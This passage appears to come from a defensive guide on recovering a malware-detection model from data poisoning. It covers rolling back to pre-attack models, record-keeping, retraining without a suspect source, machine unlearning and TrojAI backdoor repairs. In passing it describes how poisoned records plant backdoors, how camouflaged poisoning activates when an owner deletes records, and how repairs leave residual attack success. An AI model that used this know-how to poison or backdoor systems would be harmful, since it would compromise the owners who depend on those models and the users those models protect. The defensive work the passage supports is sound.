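Suppose the company discovers a backdoor tonight and traces it to a source that began sending poisoned files 50 nights ago. All 50 models since then are suspect. If the company knows the trigger, it can test its stored models to find the first one that responds. By halving the range with each test, it can search a year of nightly models in at most nine tests, without retraining. This search assumes that the backdoor persisted once a model had learned it. The company should then go back further, to a model that predates the source's first poisoned record, because earlier models may have trained on a few poisoned files without showing a visible effect.

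The restored model's data must also be clean. If the pipeline trains on all accumulated records, the next nightly run will learn the backdoor again from the old poison. To choose a safe version and rebuild from it, the company needs:

- a copy of every released model, with the code that extracted its features and the name of any earlier model it started from;
- the exact batches that trained each model;
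- the source, labeller, arrival date and later changes of every record;
- the gate results and thresholds for each release.

These records must go back to before the attack began. NSA accepts that owners of append-only databases may need to delete old material. But if the malware company deletes training data after 90 days, it cannot rebuild a model from before an attack that began 120 days ago. It should keep the anchor model and its data for longer.

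Even after a successful rollback, the company may have to block urgent threats by their file hashes until it has a new model, because a model from 50 nights ago was not trained on malware that has appeared since. The company should also use the restored model to recheck files that the suspect models classified as benign. If any of those verdicts became training labels, it has to remove them from the training data.

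### Retraining without the suspect data

Retraining keeps recent knowledge that a rollback would lose. It works well if the company removes all the poison, but Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that unidentified poisoned records can plant the backdoor again. If the company finds 150 of 200 poisoned files, the remaining 50 would still give the attacker a 60% success rate in the planted-poison example.

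Removing everything from the responsible source is safer. If the 64 sources are equally large, one source supplies about 7,800 of the 500,000 records that arrive in 50 nights, or 1.6%. Losing these records should do little harm unless the source is the only supplier of some kind of file.

Removing data can also trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes camouflaged poisoning, in which an attacker adds records that together have little effect, then asks the model's owner to delete some of them. When the owner retrains without those records, the rest make the model misclassify an input the attacker chose. The experiments used images, but a malware-detection company that honours customers' deletion requests could face the same problem. The company should treat a model retrained after any deletion as a new candidate and send it through every gate. If it suspects one account of poisoning, it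 should look for others the same person may control.

### Removing the behaviour from the trained model

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the effect of chosen records without retraining from scratch. Ideally, the result would match a model that was never trained on them. Unlearning could save the developer of a large language model months, but it would save the malware company at most two hours.

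The evidence that unlearning can remove poisoning is mixed. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, found some promise in current methods but concluded that they are not "ready for prime time" and offer limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) assumed that the model's owner had already identified the poisoned data, yet results still varied greatly with the attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 flipped labels in CIFAR-10, but not when unlearning 5,000.

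Schoepf and Foster address the harder case, in which the owner knows only some of the poison. Retraining without the known poisoned records fails here, so unlearning may work better if it can also weaken the effect of poison that nobody has found. Their method caused an average accuracy loss of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. Even that loss would probably fail the malware company's evaluation gate, which allows a loss of half a point.

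Other repairs do not require the poisoned records at all. SEAM, a method from the TrojAI programme, first retrains the model on clean inputs with random labels, so that it forgets both its normal task and the backdoor. It then teaches the normal task again with a small set of correctly labelled inputs. To compare repairs, the programme used a score called fidelity:

*fidelity = (S₀ − S₁)/S₀ × A₁/A₀*

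where *S₀* and *S₁* are the attack success rates before and after the repair, and *A₀* and *A₁* the accuracies on clean inputs. A repair that cuts attack success from 90% to 9% and accuracy from 97% to 95% scores 0.88. That looks good, but an attacker who could make 25 independent attempts would still have about a 91% chance of at least one success.

In one TrojAI test on image classifiers, pruning, which removes some of a model's parameters, left an attack success rate of 24%. It also reduced accuracy to 71% on backdoored models and 51% on clean ones, so pruning as a precaution would have ruined good models. A method that corrects a model's internal activity as the model processes each input left an attack success rate of 7% and kept accuracy at 96% or more. Its developers had trained it on 288 other classifiers, half of them backdoored. In a separate test with reference images from a different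 domain, the attack success rate was 29%.

Reese and colleagues conclude from the programme that nobody has yet found a way to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance. Part of the backdoor may remain after a repair, so the defender cannot be certain that the model is clean. The malware company should therefore restore a model from before the attack and retrain it without data from the responsible source. A company that bought a poisoned pretrained model may have neither an earlier version nor the training data. It should ask the supplier for a clean replacement, and use a repaired model in the meantime only if it can tolerate some risk.
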